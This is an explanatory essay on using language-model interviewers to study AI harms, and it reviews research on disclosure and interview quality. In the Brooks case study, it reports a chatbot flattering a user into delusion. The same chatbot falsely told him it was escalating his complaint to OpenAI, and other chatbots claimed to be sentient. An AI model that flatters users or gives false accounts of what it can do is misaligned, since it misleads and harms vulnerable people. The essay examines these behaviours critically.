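# Using AI Interviewers to Ask People About Harms from AI

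## What is an AI interviewer, and why use one to study AI harms?

An AI interviewer is a computer system that conducts interviews by itself. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Following a guide written by a researcher, it asks open questions in text or voice and follows up on the answers. Social scientists have used these systems to ask people about investing, voting and what gives their lives meaning. Researchers and AI companies now also use them to ask people about AI, including what went wrong. Anthropic, for example, has a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. Here, *AI harm* means injury, loss or distress that a person attributes to the behaviour or use of an AI system, whether or not the system was the cause.

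*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter and father of three, asked ChatGPT about the number pi one evening in May 2025. Within about three weeks, the chatbot had persuaded him that he had invented a new mathematics, that this mathematics could break the encryption banks and governments rely on, and that he had to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and scanned the line at his son's school for agents. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy, and it always said no. He then tried another chatbot, Google's Gemini. His first questions were leading, and Gemini replied that a working theory would make him a modern-day Einstein. He stopped believing in the theory only after he asked again in neutral, hypothetical terms and Gemini put the odds at "approaching 0%".

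Suppose a researcher wants to know how those weeks affected Brooks and sends him a link to a chat window. There, a language model asks him to describe in his own words what happened with the chatbot. Would he tell it what he would tell a person? How far could the researcher rely on his answers?

### What asking can add

An interview produces an *account*, which is what a participant says happened rather than what anyone can show happened. In Brooks's case, the record also has gaps, even though his conversation with ChatGPT survives and runs to more than a million words.

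Chat logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and labelled them with 28 codes. They found that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. But the team had no health outcomes or official diagnoses, and the logs often left out part of a user's history with chatbots. It is also hard to tell from a log what a user believed. The team used a language model for most of the labelling, and had to revise its instructions many times to get it to separate roleplay from sincere statements. One participant began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. An interviewer could ask that person when they stopped pretending.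 They might misremember, but their answer would be a kind of evidence that the log doesn't contain.

Benchmarks are standardised tests of how AI models behave. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and finds that current models still behave in the ways associated with such spirals. Tests like this are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure what happens in users' lives, such as whether someone lost a job.

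Incident databases at least record individual cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an entry on Brooks in its incident monitor. The entry, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), is a short machine-generated summary of press coverage that gives the hours he spent and mentions "significant personal consequences". Milton reports some of those consequences: colleagues noticed that his work was slipping, his youngest son told him in tears that he hated pi, and Brooks was still struggling to concentrate months after the chat ended. He resigned at the end of 2025 to work full time for the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences.

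The same group ran a web form, and the results are perhaps the clearest argument for interviewing. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from the form, 95 by the affected people themselves and 90 by relatives, partners and others. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of the reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%. The paired clinicians who read the reports agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Morrin and colleagues suspect that the reports were too brief, because they did not always describe how firmly the person held the belief or whether the person had checked it against reality. Eight reports described recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms, so the outcome of most cases is unclear. A couple of follow-up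 questions about what people meant would have helped with all of these problems, but a form doesn't allow for them.

They would not have helped with everything. The people who filled in the form chose to do so, and nobody verified what they wrote. Raters found loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognises a belief as mistaken or a state as illness, 37.9 percentage points more often in second-hand reports. Relatives may write in about worse cases. It's also plausible that people who have lost insight would struggle to report it, in which case even a very good interview with them would miss what a spouse could see.

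### How an AI interviewer works

Most AI interviewers imitate the *semi-structured interview*, which has a fixed list of main questions and free follow-up questions. *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (Chopra and Haaland, 2023) describes the usual guide, which covers three to five broad topics. Each topic starts with an open question ("Can you tell me about..."), followed by *probes*, which ask for more detail on what the participant has just said ("Can you say a little more about X?"). Participants therefore don't all get the same interview. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), an interview study of people whose work includes measuring harms from language models, notes beside its guide that the order of questions varied and that some participants got extra ones.

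*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source platform of the same name that uses three kinds of agent to decide what to ask next at each turn. Each agent is an instance of a language model with its own instructions and one narrow task. A classification agent answers yes-or-no questions, a reformulating agent rewords main questions, and a probing agent writes probes. In an imaginary interview guide for Brooks, for example, the next main question is "How did this affect your work?"

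1. The classification agent checks the transcript to see whether he has already answered that question.
2. If he hasn't, the system asks it. If he has, the reformulating agent can build his earlier answer into the question: "You said you used up a week of holiday. Can you tell me more about what was going on at work?" A researcher who wants identical wording for everybody can switch this step off.
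3. Brooks answers. Before any probe, a further check looks for a refusal. If he has declined to answer, the interview moves on.
4. Otherwise the probing agent writes a follow-up question, using the transcript, the researcher's notes on the topic and any sample probes in the guide.
5. After each probe, another check decides whether the question has had enough follow-ups. If it hasn't, the process returns to step 3.

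The guide and the yes-or-no checks determine the course of the interview, so the models mostly control only the wording. Gårdhus and colleagues designed it this way because interviews are hard to compare when the questions vary from one interview to the next. They also designed the platform for models that researchers can run on their own machines, which keeps the transcripts private and the model version constant. This privacy is especially useful for research on AI harm. For example, a university could interview Brooks about ChatGPT without sending his answers to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and which he is now suing.

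*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) takes the opposite approach, using one model and one long prompt. Part of the prompt gives the topic and an outline; the rest is general advice from sociology, such as letting the respondent lead, asking for concrete events instead of abstractions, and trying to understand people as they understand themselves. Within those instructions, the model makes up its questions as it goes. The platform responds quickly, and a researcher can adapt it to a new subject within minutes, but the researcher has less control over what it asks. If the model asks one participant "What happened?" and another "How did the chatbot mislead you?", a difference between their answers may come from the wording.

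Chopra and Haaland's earlier system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, falls somewhere in between. It has four agents, one of which screens messages for attempts to derail the interview, and the researcher sets the number of probes per topic in advance. More checking adds delay, and participants waited a median of about six seconds for each question.

No arrangement of agents makes the output fully predictable. Gårdhus and colleagues warn that a model may steer towards unintended topics or refer back to something the participant never said. Such errors are annoying in an interview about shares, but they seem much worse for someone whose complaint is that a chatbot kept telling him false things.

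### How the asking can change the answer

Survey researchers have names for the ways in which an interview can shape its own results, and most of them apply to Brooks.

An *interviewer effect* is a change in answers caused by who or what asks the questions. Something similar happened with Brooks, though no researcher was present. He sidestepped colleagues who asked what was going on. He also played it down to his brother, then told ChatGPT that he was doing so.

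A *mode effect* comes from the channel, such as text, telephone or face to face. Chopra and Haaland suggest that typing may give people a greater sense of privacy and control than speaking does. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) tested AI interviews by text and by voice, and some voice participants complained that the system broke the flow by replying too fast or too slowly. Mode effects are easy to confuse with the effect of being interviewed by a machine. If Brooks says more when typing to a machine than when talking to a person on the telephone, either the machine or the typing could be the reason.

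*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A man in Brooks's position might claim that he had doubted the chatbot all along. Geiecke and Jaravel found a hint that an AI interviewer could weaken this tendency. They interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some of those who preferred an AI interviewer said it was because they found it non-judgmental.

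*Demand characteristics* are cues that tell participants what the researcher hopes or expects to hear. Moore and colleagues recruited volunteers for their study of chat logs by describing it as research on whether chatbots sometimes act in ways that "could unintentionally cause harm". It's hard to see how else they could have found the right people, but anyone who signed up knew roughly what kind of story the researchers were looking for.

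People may also decide whether to take part, or what to say, based on who runs the study, which is called the *sponsor effect*. Someone suing OpenAI might refuse an interview with OpenAI but accept one with a university.

All of these can affect both disclosure and elaboration. *Disclosure* is telling an interviewer something sensitive or embarrassing that the participant could have withheld. *Elaboration* is how fully a participant develops an answer. A participant can do one without the other. For example, Brooks might type "my son cried" to a machine and say no more, or talk to a person for ten minutes and never mention his son.

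### Why use one anyway

Human interviewing is slow, so studies are small. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), researchers got 573 responses when they recruited users of companion chatbots, and they interviewed 18 people for an hour each. They used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found in a large body of social media data, not to generalise, and 18 interviews were enough for new themes to stop appearing.

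Conventional interview studies typically include 20 people or fewer, which may be too few for studying AI harms. The cases seem to be uncommon and quite different from one another, so a researcher would want many accounts to see which features recur. Chopra and Haaland used an AI interviewer to ask 395 Americans why people avoid the stock market, in interviews averaging 30 minutes in August and September 2023. They estimate that the method cuts cost and time by at least a factor of ten, and argue that a conventional sample would have missed much of what they found. Geiecke and Jaravel's platform can run thousands of interviews within hours. In their study of what gives life meaning, with 466 Americans, pets came up as often as religion and spirituality, and a questionnaire written in advance might well not have listed pets.

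Another reason to use an AI interviewer is to reach people who don't speak English. Moore and colleagues excluded non-English chat logs, and 68.6% of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from North America. People elsewhere presumably have bad experiences with chatbots too. Geiecke and Jaravel switched their interviewer from English to French with little trouble, whereas a team of human interviewers would have had to hire French speakers. Participants can also open a link at any hour, without an appointment or a video call with a stranger.

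Most of this evidence comes from people talking about topics such as investments and politics, so it may not apply to someone describing a breakdown. Gårdhus and colleagues state that the current version of AInterviewer is not equipped to take sensitive information from vulnerable people. Interviewing more volunteers also doesn't remove self-selection bias.

### An instrument of the same kind as the thing studied

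An AI interviewer that asks Brooks about ChatGPT looks and writes like ChatGPT, and may run on a model from the same company. There is no such overlap between interviewer and topic when an AI interviewer asks about the stock market.

An AI interviewer resembles ChatGPT in more than its chat window. ChatGPT kept Brooks going with follow-up questions, such as whether he wanted to write a thesis or name the theory, and took his own view of events as its starting point. Good interviewing technique is rather similar. Gårdhus and colleagues want probes to support the interviewee's own narratives, and Geiecke and Jaravel prompt their AI interviewer to show "cognitive empathy". These are ordinary courtesies from a human researcher, but Brooks has already experienced them from a language model.

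Brooks has also already tried complaining to a chatbot. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that once Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT assured him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that the matter would be "logged, reviewed, and taken seriously". None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no such function. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and read the whole exchange, found the claims so convincing that he checked with the company. So if an AI interviewer told Brooks that a researcher would read his answers, he would have good reason not to believe it, even if it were true.

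Others might be too trusting or loyal. All 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied treated their chatbot as a person and expressed affection for it, and 15 expressed romantic interest. After the chatbot let one user down, the user wrote to it that a true friend "wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". A participant who feels that way may criticize chatbots less when a chatbot is asking. One who feels as Brooks does may say very little, or be more critical than they would be with a human interviewer.

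## Do people disclose more to a machine?

People usually disclose a little more to a machine, at least when the question is embarrassing and the alternative is a person sitting opposite. Researchers have compared computers with human interviewers since the late 1960s. Much of that work has found more disclosure to computers, although the difference has shrunk over time, and some studies have found no difference or slightly less disclosure. Most of the studies used fixed questions with short answers, and most of the participants presumably had no grievance against computers, so the results may not apply to someone like Brooks.

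### Computer forms and human interviewers

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared what people revealed on a computer form with what they revealed to an interviewer or on paper. Each experiment's effect size, *d*, is the average disclosure on the computer minus the average in the other condition, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ). The mean effect size was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39), a modest increase in disclosure on the computer. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of people using the computer disclosed more than the average person in the comparison group.

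The experiments disagreed with one another far more than chance would allow. When Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers, the mean fell to 0.21. The size of the effect also depended on what the computer replaced, what it asked and when the study took place:

| Computer form compared with other formats | Mean effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Against face-to-face interviews | 0.62 |
| Against paper forms | 0.20 |
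| Sensitive questions | 0.35 |
| Less sensitive questions | 0.16 |
| Participant alone at the computer | 0.26 |
| Other people present | 0.15 |
| Studies from 1969–1982 | 0.63 |
| Studies from 1983–1986 | 0.28 |
| Studies from 1987–1991 | 0.44 |

Using a computer increased disclosure three times as much when compared with a human interviewer as when compared with a paper form, which suggests that most of the gain comes from removing the human interviewer. If so, a researcher who replaces a web form with an AI interviewer shouldn't expect people to disclose more, and the reason to switch would be that the AI can ask follow-up questions.

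The effect also declined over time, and was significantly smaller in studies from 1992 to 1994 than in those from 1987 to 1991. Later studies asked fewer sensitive questions and used fewer patients, but the decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at studies with sensitive questions, or only at studies of patients. They suspected that people had become more familiar with computers. Their own data didn't support this, because the effect was no smaller among students, who probably knew computers better, than among other adults. They also suggested that computer forms had come to look more like paper ones, and so felt more like a test. It's hard to extrapolate from this to a chat window in 2026, which is familiar to most people but doesn't look like a form.

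More disclosure isn't necessarily more truth. Survey researchers generally assume that an embarrassing answer is more likely to be true than a flattering one, which is reasonable but usually unchecked. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to different modes, such as a telephone interviewer or a website, and checked their answers against records. Without records, researchers can't tell whether people are answering more honestly or whether different people are choosing to answer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI voice interviewers, cites the study among several suggesting that people may be more forthcoming with automated surveys on sensitive topics. In research on AI harm, a participant's chat log could be used to check their answers,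 at least about what they typed.

### The same interviewer, with and without a person behind it

A computer form differs from a human interviewer in many ways. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) isolated one of them, which is whether people believe that somebody is listening.

The participants were 239 adults recruited through Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Each had a spoken interview with SimSensei, an animated character built to screen people for mental health problems. The interview began with small talk, such as where the participant came from. It then turned to questions about symptoms, such as how easily they slept, and ended with something more cheerful, such as what they were proud of. The character could nod, smile, ask for more detail and say that it was sorry to hear something.

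The experimenters told one group that the character ran on artificial intelligence. They told the other group that it was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose what it said. They told both groups that nobody else would be in the room and that the system preserved their anonymity. In each group, the software actually ran the character for some participants and a hidden human operator ran it for others, so the team could separate the effect of what participants believed from the effect of the software's skill.

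After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement, with items about the interviewer noticing their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, the effort to make a good impression on others. People score high on it when they claim unlikely virtues, such as never regretting a decision.

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear (16.54 against 18.61) and less impression management (56.29 against 59.76), though the difference in impression management only just reached significance (*p* = 0.05). Whether a human was really operating the character made no difference to either score. The automated version made more mistakes and got lower usability ratings, but its mistakes didn't make people any more guarded.

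The effect on fear is probably smaller than the *d* = 0.75 that Gratch and colleagues report, because their test statistic, *F*(1, 130) = 4.90, implies about half that. With two groups of similar size, *d* is roughly 2√(*F*/df), which here is 2√(4.90/130) = 0.39. That figure and the 0.37 they report for impression management are both close to Weisband and Kiesler's average.

The exclusions are also a problem. The team dropped 21 sessions because the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed. It also dropped everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character, apparently about 64 people. That left 154, and the team then lost nine more to system failures. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but they may stop being comparable once people are dropped for reasons connected with what the experimenters told them. For instance,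 someone who suspects that the "human" is really a computer may also be more suspicious in general.

In a story about a journal article by the team, USC Today, their university's news site, reported that people were more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing. The team's conference paper supports a narrower claim. In it, Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of what participants disclosed, only participants' own reports of how inclined they felt to disclose.

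My main reservation, though, would apply even to a perfect version of the experiment. People in the human condition talked to a cartoon while a stranger watched from another room, and some of them found this creepy. One said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment is good evidence that a hidden observer makes people uneasy, but much weaker evidence of how an AI interviewer would compare with a kind and experienced researcher who introduces herself.

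### Typing, talking and being looked at

In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) separated the effect of being interviewed by a machine from the effect of answering by voice or text. In 2012 they randomly assigned iPhone users to one of four interviews: by voice or by text message, with either a professional interviewer or an automated system. Everyone got the same 32 questions, 15 of which had more and less flattering answers, on topics such as drinking, sexual partners and exercise. The analysis covers the 634 people who finished both the interview and a follow-up questionnaire.

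People gave more unflattering answers by text than by voice, and more to the automated systems than to the humans. The two effects were about the same size (roughly *d* = 0.22 each, by the formula above) and statistically independent. Texting noticeably changed some estimates. For example, 46.4% of text respondents said they had ever been smokers, compared with 36.6% of voice respondents, and 25.4% said they exercised less than once a week, compared with 12.9%. So if an AI interviewer that works by text gets people to disclose more than a human on the telephone does, perhaps half of the difference comes from texting, and a human interviewer who texted could get that half too.

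The effects also varied from question to question. Automation raised disclosure about drinking, religious attendance and newspaper reading. The number of sexual partners seems at least as sensitive a topic as newspaper reading, but disclosure about it differed reliably only between text and voice.

People were less likely to start or finish an automated interview. Of those invited, 50% started an automated interview, compared with 64% for a human one. Of those who started, 51 of 372 quit the automated interviews and 18 of 345 quit the human ones. Schober and colleagues calculated that dropout could explain the whole difference in disclosure only if the people who quit automated interviews would have disclosed 98% less than those who finished, which is implausible. A researcher studying AI harm would still worry about losing them, since the people who quit may include those most harmed by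 machines.

Giving the machine a face or a voice may undo some of the benefit. *Video in Survey Interviews* compared live video interviews, recorded video of an interviewer and an ordinary web survey. On one of two measures, people disclosed less in live video than in either of the other formats. The second measure showed no significant differences. The first result fits the idea that a live listener inhibits people more than the sight of a face does, but the evidence is limited.

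*Ok Google* compared a voice assistant with an online questionnaire and found that most scores were similar. People using the assistant scored significantly higher on one scale of socially desirable answering, and three other scales differed in the same direction, but not significantly. People may have been slightly less candid with the more human-like of the two machines. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a review for health researchers, reports that Sproull and colleagues also found more socially desirable answers with a human-like computer interface than with a text one. It also notes that other researchers found little support for such an effect in social surveys.

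*Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* found no significant difference in self-reported disclosure across seven online modes. The analysis included only 152 people, about 22 per mode, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Schober and colleagues found.

All of these systems followed scripts or chose from prepared lines. A language model writes its own follow-up questions, which might draw people out or make them feel interrogated. Tirumala and colleagues, three of whom work at an AI company, VKL Research, describe an experiment by Rhim and colleagues in which more conversational chatbots got more self-disclosure but also slightly more socially desirable answers. Both can rise together because people who talk more have more opportunity to confess and to show off. People can also feel more comfortable but elaborate less, as happened with a system called InterviewBot.

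### Why people might tell a machine more

Fear of judgement is the best-supported explanation. Gratch and colleagues kept the character, the room and the promise of anonymity the same, and participants were still less afraid when they thought no human was listening. Some said that a person would have judged them. People may mainly fear being judged on the spot. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people sit opposite an interviewer but write their answers on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will read the sheet later. If AI interviews work the same way, a researcher could tell participants plainly that she will read the transcript and still keep much of the benefit.

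Anonymity is a separate matter. It means that nobody can connect an answer with the person who gave it. People often feel that computers are more anonymous, whether or not they are, and Weisband and Kiesler worried about this "illusion of privacy". Anonymity probably helps more with a form than with an interview about AI harm. In the text interviews that Schober and colleagues ran, a respondent confessed by sending a single character, such as "Y" or "b", but somebody describing a breakdown has to write out the details that make it recognisable. Brooks could leave out his name, but anyone who had read about him would recognise him from the pi, the encryption and the calls to the authorities.

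People disclose less when they fear what will happen to their data. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika in early 2025. They distinguish *horizontal* privacy, between the user and the chatbot, from *vertical* privacy, between the user and the company that runs it. Most worries were about vertical privacy. One participant found it easier to talk to Replika "because she's just a bot", and several were more willing to seek support from a chatbot than from people they knew. But participants also held things back from the companies, and many felt uncertain or powerless about what the companies did with their data. One shared sexual matters and secrets, but only secrets of "medium range", and kept the deepest ones private.

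These people had chosen to confide in chatbots, so others are probably warier. Participants would bring both attitudes to an AI interviewer. Someone might not worry about being judged by the software and still say nothing about their marriage, because they don't know where the transcript will end up. Running the model on a university's own machines, as Gårdhus and colleagues suggest, reduces the actual risk, but it affects disclosure only if participants understand the arrangement and believe it is in place.

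The usual argument for human interviewers is rapport, the feeling of getting on with the interviewer. *Quantitative conversations* argues against virtual interviewers on this ground, even for standardised surveys. It says interviewers need the flexibility to notice when behaviour that one respondent finds friendly strikes another as overfamiliar. It also cites research in which participants found it hard to say how an interviewer should respond when somebody becomes upset, because it depends so much on the situation. Tirumala and colleagues see a related weakness in AI voice interviewers, which usually turn speech into text before passing it to the language model. This loses the speaker's tone, so "I'm fine now" looks the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears.

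Gratch and colleagues hoped that a virtual human could offer rapport without judgement. That may be difficult, because people may also want to impress an interviewer who is warm enough to confide in. They cite a study by Vardoulakis in which socially desirable answering increased over time among patients who used a virtual human, but decreased among those who used a text system. A plain text window is less warm but reduces socially desirable answering, so it looks like the better choice for an embarrassing topic, at least if the participant doesn't get upset.

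### Which AI harms might this apply to?

None of these experiments asked about harm from AI, so the rest of this section is inference. Using a machine interviewer should increase disclosure most when the story makes the person telling it look bad.

Self-harm is the closest match to the existing research. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1973 computer interview about suicide risk, in which people answered more honestly about suicidal thoughts than with traditional methods and liked the assessment better. Weisband and Kiesler also found larger effects among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. If a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, they might well find it easier to tell a computer first. But people also hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what others will do, such as calling a hospital. A machine doesn't obviously reduce that fear, and might increase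 it if the participant thinks their answers could trigger an automatic alert.

People also seem likely to disclose more to a machine about dependence and romantic attachment. Chiu and Foote note that intimacy with AI companions still carries a stigma, and questions about dependence, such as "How many hours a day do you talk to it?", resemble the questions about television and drinking that survey researchers already ask. In the smartphone study, people reported more television viewing by text than by voice, and more frequent drinking to an automated system than to a human. Romance may be different, because someone who loved a chatbot may care what a language model thinks of them.

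It is harder to predict whether people will tell a machine more about being fooled by a chatbot. Many people would rather not tell a professor that a chatbot convinced them they were a genius, so less fear of judgement should help. But Gratch and colleagues also measured self-deception, the tendency to hold an unrealistically good opinion of oneself, with items such as being a completely rational person. Believing that the interviewer was a computer had no significant effect on it. So a man who falsely says, out of embarrassment, that he doubted the chatbot all along might tell a machine the truth, but he won't if he has come to believe his own account.

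For delusions, the timing of the interview probably matters. Someone who has recovered may be deeply ashamed, so the finding might apply well to them. Someone who still holds the belief sees nothing to be ashamed of, so an AI interviewer can't get them to admit to a delusion. They may still hide the belief for other reasons, such as a fear that the authorities are watching.

Many other AI harms carry little shame. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software, or an illustrator who lost clients to an image generator, is more likely to be angry than embarrassed, and may have told the story many times already. For less sensitive questions, Weisband and Kiesler found an effect of only 0.16, and the higher dropout with automated interviews could easily outweigh that gain. The kind of harm isn't a perfect guide to shame, however. Among people who lost a job because of AI, someone fired for submitting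 a report full of a chatbot's inventions would probably be more embarrassed than someone replaced by a machine.

This would matter for any study that collects both kinds of story. If an AI interviewer increases reports of romantic attachment but not of unfair rejections, attachment will look more common than it would in interviews by humans, even though the participants' experiences are the same.

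## How do AI-led interviews compare with human-led ones?

People who disclose more to a machine may still give it an account with little detail, so it also matters how whole interviews compare. In the few direct comparisons, AI interviewers collected more text than human ones. The answers were about as relevant and perhaps slightly less specific, but the studies were too small to tell. AI interviewers have clearly done better than a single open question on a web form. The participants were mostly students, survey panel members and software professionals, and none of these studies recruited people because an AI system had harmed them.

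### One chat window, two kinds of interviewer

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled comparison. The researchers offered university students a free lunch for a half-hour interview about getting help with their studies. The interview guide covered one occasion when the student needed help and got it, and another when the student needed help but didn't ask. Each student was randomly assigned a human or an AI interviewer and told which on arrival. All the students used the same chat window, and the human interviewers typed from the next room. Typing therefore can't explain a difference between the groups, as it could in many older studies. Either knowing that the interviewer was a machine or the questions the machine asked could explain a difference, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

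The two human interviewers had some experience from methods courses or research work. The AI interviewer ran on the team's own server and used the same three kinds of agent as AInterviewer. Its model, OpenHermes 2.5, is small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The humans and the AI worked from the same guide and instructions, such as to ask one question at a time and to respect a refusal.

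Two coders scored a sample of 395 answers for *specificity*, meaning how much concrete detail they contained, and for *relevance*, meaning how well they stuck to the question. Both scales run from 1 to 5. The team analysed 41 interviews:

| Average per interview, unless stated | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the participant | 3,244 | 1,968 |
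| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Median duration (minutes) | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Time to produce the next question (seconds) | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI interviewer's main advantage was speed. It took 3 seconds to produce a question, compared with 39 for a person, so it asked more than twice as many questions in a similar time and collected 65% more text. Answers were shorter with the AI interviewer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the team corrected for nine comparisons.

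Specificity probably matters most for accounts of harm, because it separates "it affected my work" from "my colleagues noticed I was missing deadlines". Guven and colleagues estimate that answers given to human interviewers score 0.16 points higher for specificity on a five-point scale, with an interval running from a human advantage of 0.71 to an AI advantage of 0.36. The two may therefore be equally good, but humans may also be half a point better, which the team acknowledges is not trivial. The scores are also a little unreliable, since the coders gave exactly the same score to only 53% of answers, though they came within one point of each other on 94%.

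On the first day of the experiment, the AI interviewer repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages unrelated to the interview. The team discarded all four AI-led interviews from that day and, reasonably, revised the system before continuing. However, it kept the day's four human-led interviews, which lowered the human average because their specificity averaged 3.21, compared with 3.88 on later days. When the team left out the first day altogether, the interval extended to a human advantage of 0.94 points.

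The skipped questions are harder to interpret. Both groups had a skip button, and five people used it a total of 22 times, all with the AI interviewer. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that people may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that they may have grown tired of repetitive probes. If refusing is easier with an AI, the skips are partly a good thing, because nobody should have to describe a breakdown just to be polite. If people were bored, the researcher lost answers for no benefit. It would help to know whether the skips came late in long runs of probes, although that might not settle the question when only five people skipped.

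The experiment provides little evidence about expert interviewers, and Guven and colleagues warn against using it to argue that AI can replace them. Chat puts human interviewers at a disadvantage because they can't use their voice or face, and the guide left out the friendly opening that interviewers normally use to build rapport. But nobody had trained the model for interviewing, and a larger one might have done better.

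### An earlier comparison with students

In 2025, Alexander Wuttke and colleagues published *AI Conversational Interviewing*, a comparison of AI-led and human-led interviews that they presented as a first. They used random assignment and rated the answers. Guven and colleagues did the same in a later study, which they describe as the first direct empirical comparison of data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. That claim is hard to accept given the earlier study, which they cite as the model for their specificity coding.

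The earlier study was tiny, however, with only six human-led and five AI-led interviews. It took place during an online seminar on survey methods, where students interviewed one another about politics and democracy. A system running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo also interviewed students with the same questionnaire, while a classmate watched for technical problems. In the abstract, Wuttke and colleagues describe assigning students to one kind of interviewer or the other, but in their description of the procedure, each student takes part in both kinds of interview, in random order. It's therefore unclear how much the two groups of interviewees overlap.

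Research assistants checked every interviewer turn against the guidelines and counted 72 breaches per AI interview and 64 per human one. Humans accounted for 94% of the cases where an interviewer should have restated an answer to check they had understood it but didn't. The AI interviewer accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, even though it had followed up well in the team's own tests. Wuttke and colleagues blame these failures on small changes to the prompt. The humans were also more likely to suggest possible answers, while the AI interviewer was more likely to pass judgement, usually with a compliment.

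Coders rated the answers to the AI interviewer as less specific (3.1 versus 3.6 out of 5) and less engaged (2.6 versus 3.2), but slightly more relevant (4.6 versus 4.3). Participants were equally satisfied with both, but found the AI interview less interesting and were less willing to do another. With 11 interviews, any of these differences could be due to chance, but specificity was lower with the AI interviewer in both studies.

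Participants gave longer answers to the AI interviewer (about 52 words) than to the human interviewers (33), but they spoke to the humans and could either type or dictate to the AI. People who typed averaged only 21 words per answer, while those who dictated throughout averaged 63. Only one participant found dictation reliable enough to use as the main method, so one talkative person may account for much of the difference. Guven and colleagues' study wasn't the first, but it improved on this one by having everyone type, which avoided the problem, and by analysing nearly four times as many interviews.

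Geiecke and Jaravel compared their AI interviewer with trained sociologists, who interviewed people face to face and online. A separate team of sociologists graded the transcripts of both the human-led and AI-led interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel conclude that the AI-led interviews were "approaching the performance of human experts", which implies that the experts were still ahead. Guven and colleagues state in a footnote that Geiecke and Jaravel's work does not compare AI-led with human-led interviews, but the July 2025 version of that work describes this comparison.

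In another exercise, sociologists read 20 AI-led transcripts and rated them against what a human expert could have achieved in the same chat window. They judged the AI interviewer comparable to an average expert. This is weaker evidence because the raters had to imagine the expert's interview.

The 2026 study of text and voice interviews, also called *AI Conversational Interviewing*, cites work by Cuevas and colleagues in which AI interviewers collected less rich data than experts did. The best guess from this evidence is that a current AI interviewer does about as well as a student with some training and somewhat worse than an expert. An expert seems the right standard for interviews about a breakdown or a lost marriage, but there aren't many experts, and they will never interview most people who have had a bad experience with a chatbot.

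### What the AI interviewer does with its turns

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the interviewer's behaviour, because two interviews can produce equally long transcripts even when one interviewer asked much better questions. Their system, InterviewBot, speaks aloud using a voice version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it an outline and a short prompt and did little tuning, to see what a researcher would get from an off-the-shelf model.

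Fifteen students at an American university each talked to InterviewBot for 15 to 30 minutes about the AI tools they used, AI in their studies and AI's effect on jobs. The study is a rare case of an AI interviewing people about AI, although it covered everyday use and not harm. A human researcher then asked the students what the interview had been like.

The researchers labelled all 428 turns that InterviewBot took. Only 21 (4.9%) were deepening probes, or between one and two per interview. Another 27.1% were acknowledgements with no question, and participants noticed the repetition. One complained that the bot "just kept saying, wow, that's interesting". Participants who felt that it was listening pointed to the turns in which it paraphrased what they had said, which made up only 7.0% of the total.

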